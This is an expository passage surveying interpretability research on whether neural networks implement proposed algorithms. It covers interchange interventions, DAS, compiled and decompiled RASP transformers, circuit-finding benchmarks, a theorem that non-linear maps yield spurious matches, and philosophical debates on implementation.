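If a variable controls a network's answers, it should help predict when those answers will be wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its five tasks included the price question from the Alpaca study and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct answer is "Mary".

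Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Use ordinary prompts to locate a variable of the algorithm in the network.
2. Run the network on a new prompt and record its answer and the activations for that variable.
3. Copy those activations into several other prompts that the network has already answered correctly.
4. Check how reliably the network then gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

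If the copied activations produce the predicted outputs in many different prompts, the network has probably computed the variable correctly, so the method predicts that the network's answer to the new prompt is correct. If the outputs are erratic, the method predicts that the answer is wrong.

The researchers compared this with two other approaches. One uses the probability that the network assigns to its own answer. The other trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish correct from incorrect answers using the activations at the end of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers tried several versions of an approach, the table shows the best.

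| Prompts | Network's own confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, ordinary | 0.94 | 0.82 | over 0.99 |
| Names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | over 0.99 |
| Exam questions, ordinary | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

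The probe was the best of the three on ordinary price questions, but its score fell sharply when the currency changed from dollars to lira. It had apparently learned signs of a correct answer that held only for the original prompts. Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of ten kinds of unfamiliar prompt, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

The method's advantage was smallest on the exam questions, where the researchers knew least about the algorithm. These questions cover subjects from law to algebra, so the causal model represents little more than the multiple-choice format. The method also needs a way to identify which outputs count as the same answer. When it compared only the first words of the output, its score on the different currency fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

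Variables with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some activations in early layers had high IIA and still predicted mistakes poorly. Huang, Tao and colleagues suggest that the network computes these early values easily whether or not its final answer is correct. They propose using prediction as a second test when two candidate locations have similar IIA. This would be useful because DAS trains directly for successful swaps but not for predicting mistakes.

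### Networks built to run a known program

Nobody knows the true program of a network trained in the usual way, so a proposed program can't be compared with it. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the program first and then building a network that runs it.

RASP is a programming language designed so that its operations correspond to those of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two main types of RASP variable. One holds a value for each position in the text. The other, called a selector, determines which positions each position reads from, as a transformer's attention does.

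For example, this program, written here in plain words, computes the share of symbols so far that are "x":

```
is_x     = 1 if the symbol is "x", otherwise 0
so_far   = select this position and all earlier ones
share    = average of is_x over the selected positions
```

For the text "x a x b", is_x is 1, 0, 1, 0 and share is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. To represent the program as a causal model, we give each position its own copy of each variable. If we force the second copy of is_x to 1, the final share rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

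*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Because researchers know which program each compiled network runs, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. According to the paper, RASP can express only some of what real transformers do, and nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in ways that may make them easier to interpret. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that different features never share directions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* adds that compiled networks use only hard attention, which reads only from selected positions, and often have more layers than the program needs. A method that works on compiled networks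 could therefore fail on trained ones.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Interchange intervention training produces more realistic networks with a known algorithm. It fixes the alignment in advance, unlike DAS, and adjusts the network's weights until swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts.

Gupta and colleagues found that the original version can miss the effects of some units, because it tests only those aligned with the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm computes v = 3x and outputs v + 2. A network could have three units, h1 = 3x, h2 = x and h3 = −x, and output h1 + h2 + h3 + 2. If we align v with h1, every swap of v succeeds. With x = 1, for example, the output is 5, and replacing h1 with its value from a run with x = 4 gives 14, as predicted. But replacing h2 with its value from that run gives 8, although h2 shouldn't affect the output according to the algorithm.

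They therefore developed a stricter version of the training, which also requires that swapping any component outside the alignment leave the output unchanged. They trained networks with both versions until every swap of an aligned component succeeded on the validation data. Some components outside the alignment still had large effects in networks trained with the original version, but they had almost none in networks trained with the stricter one. An alignment can therefore have an IIA of 100% and still be an incomplete account of how a network reaches its output.

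*CAuSE* (2025) uses the original version of interchange intervention training to produce explanations in words for classifiers that combine several types of input, such as text and images. It describes the training as a way to make one model mirror another's decision-making. The results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that researchers should also check the components that have no counterpart in the other model.

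Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers trained with the stricter version. Of these, 85 run RASP programs, and the other follows a simplified algorithm for the task with Mary and John. In the example network they show, the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained one. On normally trained networks, methods for finding circuits (the components and connections that perform a task) also behaved more as they did on the InterpBench networks than as they did on compiled ones.

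In one less reassuring check, replacing activations with zeros showed that components outside the intended circuits also had effects. Gupta and colleagues say that the networks may not entirely follow the intended algorithms, but also that many researchers consider this kind of replacement unreliable.

### Whether the methods find the true circuit

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits in 16 of the InterpBench networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections and removes those with little effect, performed best. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions. One version of it performed about as well as ACDC, but the simple version did poorly. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing on these networks, whose circuits are known. An earlier comparison had found little difference between those two methods, but it relied on circuits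 that people had worked out by hand.

*MIB* ran a similar test on a network trained to follow a known algorithm for the task with Mary and John. Each method's score was again the chance that it ranked a true connection above a false one. The best method scored 0.81, and random choice scored 0.44. Directly patching each connection scored 0.28, although it measures each effect instead of estimating it. The researchers suggest that patching had uneven results across the benchmark because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

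In these experiments, some methods recovered much of a known circuit in a small network. Finding a circuit is only part of finding the program, because a circuit shows which parts of the network matter but not what their values represent. Gupta and colleagues did not test DAS, but they suggest doing so in future work. Each of their networks also performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same units for many tasks.

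### Extracting a program from a trained network

Decompiling, the reverse of compiling, recovers a program from a network. Several researchers have done this for networks that Tracr compiled, and others have trained special transformers whose weights are easy to convert into code. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers trained by standard methods.

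The researchers first translate the whole network into a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale the activations, can be replaced with linear ones. But the result may be far too long to read, because it has a separate variable for every path information can take through the layers. They then remove parts that have little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining weights with simple operations, such as "select the previous position".

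A one-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a text translated into a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network for the same task translated into one of 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to a three-line program that counts how often each symbol occurs and outputs the one with the highest count.

Another program checks sequences of brackets nested at most four deep. At each position, it computes what fractions of the symbols so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. It allows an opening bracket next if fewer than four brackets are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the text if none are open. After "(()", for example, one bracket is open, so either bracket can come next, but the text cannot end yet.

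The researchers trained the networks on sequences of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in networks that still worked on the longer sequences. The results mostly agreed:

| Tasks | Networks that handled longer sequences | Networks that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | Programs extracted for all 8 tasks | None extracted for 3 tasks |
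| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | Programs extracted for 9 of 14 languages | None extracted for 3 languages |

Failing to extract a short program from a network doesn't establish that the network has none. The researchers plausibly interpret failure on networks that couldn't handle longer sequences as a sign that those networks have no short program to find, but the method also failed on five networks that did handle longer sequences. It worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but not for 3, because that network's normalisation steps couldn't be made linear.

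A successful extraction also leaves some doubt about whether the program matches the network under intervention. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues accept a program if it gives the same outputs as the network on at least 90% of test inputs, but this doesn't check whether matching interventions have matching effects. The operations come from the network's own weights, which makes the programs more credible than ones that merely reproduce its outputs. But the simplification may remove some of the network's steps that matter only under intervention.

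### Tasks, sources and sizes of the tested algorithms

Most of these experiments use short prompts with one correct answer, often just a word or number. They cover grammar, simple arithmetic, logic, facts about cities and stories with two characters. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how language models choose pronouns. Many studies exclude inputs that the network gets wrong, so they reveal more about how it succeeds than how it fails. None of the experiments tests a complete algorithm for open-ended work such as writing an essay or a long program.

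In most cases the researchers thought of the algorithm themselves or took it from earlier work. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that IIA requires researchers to propose an algorithm before studying the network, and that it works only for tasks they can specify completely. Program extraction partly answers the first objection, because it starts from the network's weights. So far it has worked only on small transformers trained for one task each. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, although it might contain short ones for particular tasks.

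The algorithms are also small. The price question needs two intermediate variables, and each of the causal models that Pîslar and colleagues combined has only one. In the algorithm for multiple-choice questions, the network looks up the position of the correct answer from the prompt. This leaves out the hardest part, which is how the network determines which answer is correct.

These hypotheses avoid most of the difficulties of turning programs into causal models because they have few variables and a fixed form of prompt. Researchers can write them as finite models without cycles from the start. The extracted programs are closer to ordinary software because the same few lines apply to texts of different lengths, and each length gives a causal model with a different number of variables.

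## Whether a match shows that the network runs the algorithm

When swaps succeed, the network behaves like the algorithm under some way of reading its activations. Whether the network therefore runs the algorithm depends on which ways of reading we allow. Philosophers argued about this long before anyone tested it on neural networks.

### Stones and computations

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued against the idea that implementing a computation requires only a mapping from physical states to computational states, because almost any object would then implement almost any computation. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B and A. In the same time, a stone warming in the sun passes through three states, each slightly warmer than the last. If we map the first and third to A and the second to B, the stone has run the program by that definition.

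This mapping covers a single run and treats each state as an undivided whole. Chalmers instead treats a computation's state as a list of parts. He replied that an object implements the computation only if it has a separate physical part for each part on the list, and only if these physical parts affect one another as the computation specifies, even in cases that never arise. The stone has no part that corresponds to B2 in the pair-comparison circuit, so nothing we could do to it would count as forcing B2 to 1. Constructive abstraction places similar requirements on a network.

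Researchers usually re-describe a trained network's layers before looking for groups that match the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard include this step in their definition of implementation, which they call abstraction-under-translation. Under this definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. The definition must also specify which translations count, because if all of them do, it faces a stronger form of the problem of the stone.

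### A theorem about neural networks

Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map can serve as the translation of a layer, an algorithm matches a network whenever five assumptions hold:

- **Countable inputs:** We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts or digital images.
- **No lost information:** Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
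- **Reachable outputs:** For every layer and every output, some setting of the layer's units makes the network choose that output without a tie.
- **Enough room:** Each variable of the algorithm can have its own unit, in an order that puts causes before effects, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- **A solved task:** The network gives the right answer to every input.

The match covers every interchange intervention, including those whose source run already contains a swap. It doesn't cover forcing units to arbitrary values.

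The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly loses no information, provided that it calculates with unlimited precision. But some networks violate the assumptions. In the thirteen-unit network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, all the hidden units are 0 for both the input (0, 0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 0, 0). If an algorithm copies A1 into a variable V and later compares V with A2, V is 0 for one of these inputs and 1 for the other, so no re-description of a hidden layer can recover it.

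### How the proof works

The "and" network from the discussion of DAS outputs "true" if the sum of its two hidden units, H1 + H2, is greater than 1.8. This sum equals 1.28x1 + 0.60x2, so the network never computes whether its inputs are equal.

Now take an algorithm that does check. Its variable V is 1 if x1 equals x2 and otherwise 0, and it outputs "true" if V and x1 are both 1. This is a correct but roundabout way to compute "and". We can make the network match it as follows:

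1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Re-describe the hidden layer with two new coordinates, Z1 and Z2, and set both to the number of the input.
2. Read V from Z1, so that 1 and 4 mean V = 1, while 2 and 3 mean V = 0.
3. To swap V, take Z1 from the source and Z2 from the base. If the two inputs differ, this gives a pair of unequal numbers, which never occurs in an ordinary run.
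4. Since ordinary runs don't use these pairs, we can choose which activations each one stands for. Choose activations that make the network output what the algorithm predicts.

| Base | Source | V after the swap | Algorithm's output | Z1, Z2 | Activations chosen for H1, H2 | H1 + H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | true | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | false | 2, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
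| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | false | 2, 4 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 |

There are twelve such pairs, and we can give each its own activations, so the map stays reversible. All 16 swaps then succeed, so the IIA is 100%.

The general proof does this layer by layer. Because the inputs are countable, there are enough real numbers to give each state its own code. Step 4 requires every output to be reachable. The unit left over in each layer preserves information about the base, as Z2 does here. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as extreme overfitting, since constructing the map requires complete knowledge of the network's states.

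A linear map can't do this. On the base (1, 0), H1 + H2 is 1.28, so swapping in V from (0, 0) or from (1, 1) would have to raise the sum by more than 0.52 to make the output "true". With a linear map, the change from swapping in V from (0, 1) equals those two changes added together. That swap would therefore also make the output "true", but the algorithm predicts "false".

### Matches with untrained networks

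A map may exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch a layer without losing information. Their first task was a version of the pair comparison in which each object is a list of four numbers. In the trained network, rotations matched the circuit with B1 and B2 much less well in the third hidden layer than in earlier ones, while the more flexible maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. In an untrained network with random weights, the IIA exceeded 80%, although guessing would score about 50%.

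They then used the task with Mary and John, in which the model must name the recipient. The algorithm's one internal variable is whether the giver is the person named first. Flexible maps reached near-perfect IIA on untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn this task even after full training.

The theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The first experiment also used continuous inputs, which aren't countable. A perfect match with an untrained network is impossible if we test every swap, because swapping a value from an input into itself changes nothing, so the network's wrong answers stay wrong. Randomly chosen pairs of inputs rarely include such a swap. On other swaps, a flexible map can learn to compute the answer from the activations and then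 write in new activations that produce it. So even when IIA is high, much of the computation may take place in the map rather than in the network.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to teach a network a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it followed. The task was to decide whether Q is true along with at least one of P and R, where each letter stands for an equality between two of the inputs. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then joins them with "or". The other computes Q and "P or R", then joins them with "and". When the network was trained to use the first, linear maps matched that algorithm perfectly in the relevant layer, but matched the second only about 75% of the time. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored close to 100%, so the test could no longer identify which one the network had been trained to use.

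Even the flexible maps reached an IIA of only about 50% for one algorithm, which copies the first object of the pair-comparison task into a variable and computes the answer from that copy and the other three objects. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the activations had lost information about the input, but found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million. They concluded that the map was too small. It reached over 99% on its training data with 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% with 1.28 million.

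The hidden layers' activations may explain why the map was so hard to learn. Inputs that agreed on both comparisons could have very similar activations, while inputs that disagreed on one were much further apart. The network had kept the identity of the first object only as tiny differences in activation. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the failure as a sign of how hard the theorem's maps are to learn, but it concerned only this algorithm. Flexible maps for the circuit with B1 and B2 were easy enough to find.

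### Several algorithms without any translation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues found that a network can match more than one algorithm even when researchers use only its original units. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms, each a different combination of logic gates, and for each gate they searched every group of units. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, and together they matched the network in 159 ways.

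The researchers also tried the opposite order, finding a working part of the network first and interpreting it afterwards. In the same network, 85 subnetworks computed "exclusive or" perfectly by themselves. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

Larger networks had more matches. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of matches, but adding more than four gates did not reduce it further. These networks are tiny, but a larger one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers alone.

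Many of these matches may be compatible with each other. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as conflicting explanations, but if one layer computes a value and the next layer passes it on, both layers contain the value. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats it as normal for two models to have several alignments. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly argues that agreement under intervention isn't enough by itself to establish where the network represents each variable. Two different algorithms with perfect scores are a more serious problem, because at least one of them may misdescribe the network's steps.

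Méloux and colleagues consider choosing the simplest explanation but doubt that a difference of one unit is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They prefer to require a causal justification for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out, which is similar to what the stricter form of interchange intervention training does. They also note that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities and make the same predictions.

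### The rival circuit as an implementation

Under a permissive definition, the rival pair-comparison circuit implements the original, although none of its own variables compares the second pair. Its D2 contains the whole answer, and C copies D2. But the rival becomes the original circuit if we treat D1 as B1 and define B2 as 1 when D1 equals D2.

The difficulty is in what it means to force B1. Forcing D1 alone isn't enough, because C doesn't depend on it. The translation requires two replacements:

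- To force B1 to 1, set D1 to 1 and make D2 compute whether A3 equals A4.
- To force B1 to 0, set D1 to 0 and make D2 compute whether A3 differs from A4.

The table shows this for the input 1, 0, 1, 0.

| | D1 | D2 | C | B2, or "does D1 equal D2?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only D1 forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row agrees with the original circuit, where forcing B1 to 1 leaves B2 at 0 and changes the answer to no. Forcing only D1 changes B2 but not the answer. The replacements also depend on earlier interventions. If we have already forced B2 to 1, forcing B1 to 1 must set D2 to the constant 1, because D2 should no longer depend on A3 and A4.

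These operations satisfy the same algebraic rules as hard interventions, so the definition gives no formal reason to exclude them. Still, many people would deny that someone who solved the task by the rival method was using the original algorithm. In the translated circuit, B2 compares the second pair only because we defined it by undoing part of the calculation in D2.

### Judging an algorithm by new inputs

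Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the permissive definition anyway. On one influential view, explaining a system means knowing how it would respond to interventions and being able to control it. They argue that a match under any translation fully meets that standard. With it, researchers know what to do to the network to get each result the algorithm predicts, and they can change one variable without disturbing the others. They suggest reading the proof of the theorem as a recipe for this kind of control.

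They say that not every such match explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after it has learned something new. Suppose a child solves the pair-comparison task with shapes and faces, and we think she uses the original circuit. She should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, if she can tell them apart. If she fails, the circuit described a narrower skill than we thought.

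Our map for the "and" network is useless for this purpose because it is a look-up table with no entry for a fifth input. The theorem guarantees a perfect map covering every possible input, including untried ones, but to construct it we would already need to know the network's activations and the algorithm's answer for each input. In practice, the test is whether a map learned from some inputs works on others.

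Sutter and colleagues ran such a test with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. When the test sentences contained only names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data, the flexible map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model it still matched perfectly, and a linear map also did reasonably well. The untrained model had passed before because the new test sentences reused names from the map's training data. "New inputs" is therefore too vague a standard unless researchers say what is new about them.

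A flexible map could in principle learn the task well enough to handle new inputs too, and its success would then again be weak evidence about the network. A safer test is how well the algorithm predicts the network's own answers. An algorithm that always names the right recipient poorly predicts the answers of a model that hasn't learned the task, however high its IIA. In contrast, in their work on unfamiliar prompts, Huang, Tao and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables that helped predict when a trained model would be wrong.

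Rival algorithms can still make the same predictions. The two pair-comparison circuits agree on every input, and they also agree on the arrows once we code those as 0 and 1. They might differ in how easily they adapt. If the subject had to start comparing the second pair by colour, the original circuit would need a new mechanism only for B2, whereas the rival would have to change D2, which combines that comparison with everything else. Geiger, Harding and Icard include further learning among the things a good explanation should predict, so retraining a network could distinguish algorithms that its present answers can't.

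### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers avoid the theorem by using only linear maps, usually rotations. One reason is that each layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption when they compare brain activity with computational models. In the Pythia experiments, IIA with linear maps also rose with the model's own ability during training, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so these maps may also supply part of the answer.

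The restriction would be a mistake if networks store important variables non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues found the clearest example in small recurrent networks they trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol has a direction, and its position in the sequence determines how far the activations move in that direction. Suppose the distances for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "a, b, a" is then stored as 1.01 in the direction for "a" and 0.1 in the direction for "b". To change only the third symbol, we have to separate its 0.01 from the first symbol's 1, and no rotation can do this because both lie in the same direction.

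Evidence that large language models use non-linear representations is disputed. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The two statements are compatible. A circle is curved, but it lies in a plane, which a rotation can separate from the rest of a layer. DAS can therefore find a circular variable if it has at least two coordinates to work with. Research on a network that plays the board game Othello gives another reason for caution, because researchers first reported a non-linear representation of the board and later work found a linear one.

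Linear maps can also produce false matches, as *Parasite Features* shows for the carried digit in addition. A simplified version uses two numbers, c and s. The first, c, is 1 if the ones digits carry and −1 if they don't. The second, s, is the activation along a direction, and it is 0 in ordinary runs. Setting s to 1 raises the answer by 10, and setting it to −1 lowers the answer by 10. Suppose the network never uses c to set s.

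We now use a reversible linear map to describe the layer with Z1 = c and Z2 = s − c/2. For 27 + 64, c is 1 and s is 0, so Z2 is −1/2. If we replace Z1 with its value for 18 + 11, which is −1, and keep Z2 fixed, s becomes −1 and the answer falls from 91 to 81. The school algorithm predicts this result, but the map created the link between c and s.

*Parasite Features* proves that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, even if the two are perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers learned a match for the carried digit and then deleted the two dimensions it used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed them. The researchers could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible account of addition would predict. Models sometimes compensate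 for deleted parts, so the small drop isn't conclusive by itself, but together these results make a strong case that the match was false.

Each map in these experiments was a rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates. Rotations alone were worse at producing the false matches, though the paper proves that they can do so under stricter conditions. Comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the one that steers the output is a useful check. The two directions lined up for a genuine match, which involved subject-verb number agreement, but were perpendicular for the false matches. Limiting how much the maps can stretch might also help, because the proof relies on amplifying the difference between inputs until it is large enough to change the output.

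### Penalising complexity

Another option is to allow any map but penalize complexity. The rotation that recovers x1 and x2 in the "and" network has one angle, while our look-up table has sixteen entries and would need more for every new input. Similarly, a map with eight layers matched the 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every stage of training, but maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later. The complexity needed for a match therefore provides information about the network that the best achievable IIA does not.

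It is hard to decide how accurate a map must be to justify its complexity. Researchers faced the same question with probes, since a powerful probe may learn to compute a property itself instead of reading it from the activations. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring the length of its description. Sutter and colleagues say that none of these methods settled the question, and they offer no rule of their own for choosing a map.

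An untrained copy of the network is a good baseline even without such a rule. If a map does as well on the copy as on the trained network, its success can't be evidence of what the network learned. The flexible map for Pythia passed this comparison with new names but not with familiar ones. But the baseline wouldn't have helped with the network trained on a known algorithm, because the flexible maps gave both algorithms near-perfect scores in that same network.

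### Asking what the states represent

Some philosophers would decide what a system's states represent before asking which algorithm it runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard count a state as representing a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. In the original pair-comparison circuit, B2 meets all three conditions. It is 1 exactly when A3 equals A4, and the output depends on it. If both faces are smiling and we force B2 to 0, it wrongly represents them as different, and the circuit gives the wrong answer.

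The conditions are harder to apply to a contrived match. In our re-description of the "and" network, Z1 carries information about whether the inputs are equal, because it identifies the input. Changing Z1 also changes the output just as the algorithm predicts. We may still want to deny that the network uses this information, since its output depends only on a weighted sum, but to do so we need some other reason to reject the translation.

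Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that no set of values in the rival circuit can represent "the first pair is the same" in the way the original algorithm requires, so the representation has to be an operation that replaces mechanisms. Someone who insists that representations are states would therefore reject the match, although Geiger, Harding and Icard don't insist on this.

Whether a network misrepresents something also depends on which algorithm we compare it to. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal. If we compare it to an altered circuit that also treats that pair as equal, the two match exactly, and the network's answer no longer counts as an error. So to explain error, we can't simply choose the algorithm with the highest score.

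These conditions could filter out bad matches only if we had a way to assign meaning that didn't already depend on the algorithm. Many philosophers think that an internal state gets its meaning largely from its causal role, and the algorithm describes that role. Nicholas Shea has proposed that we attribute representations to a network only if they help explain how it generalises. Geiger, Harding and Icard find this sensible when the aim is to predict new cases. Shea's proposal would exclude our look-up table, but for the same reason the prediction test does.
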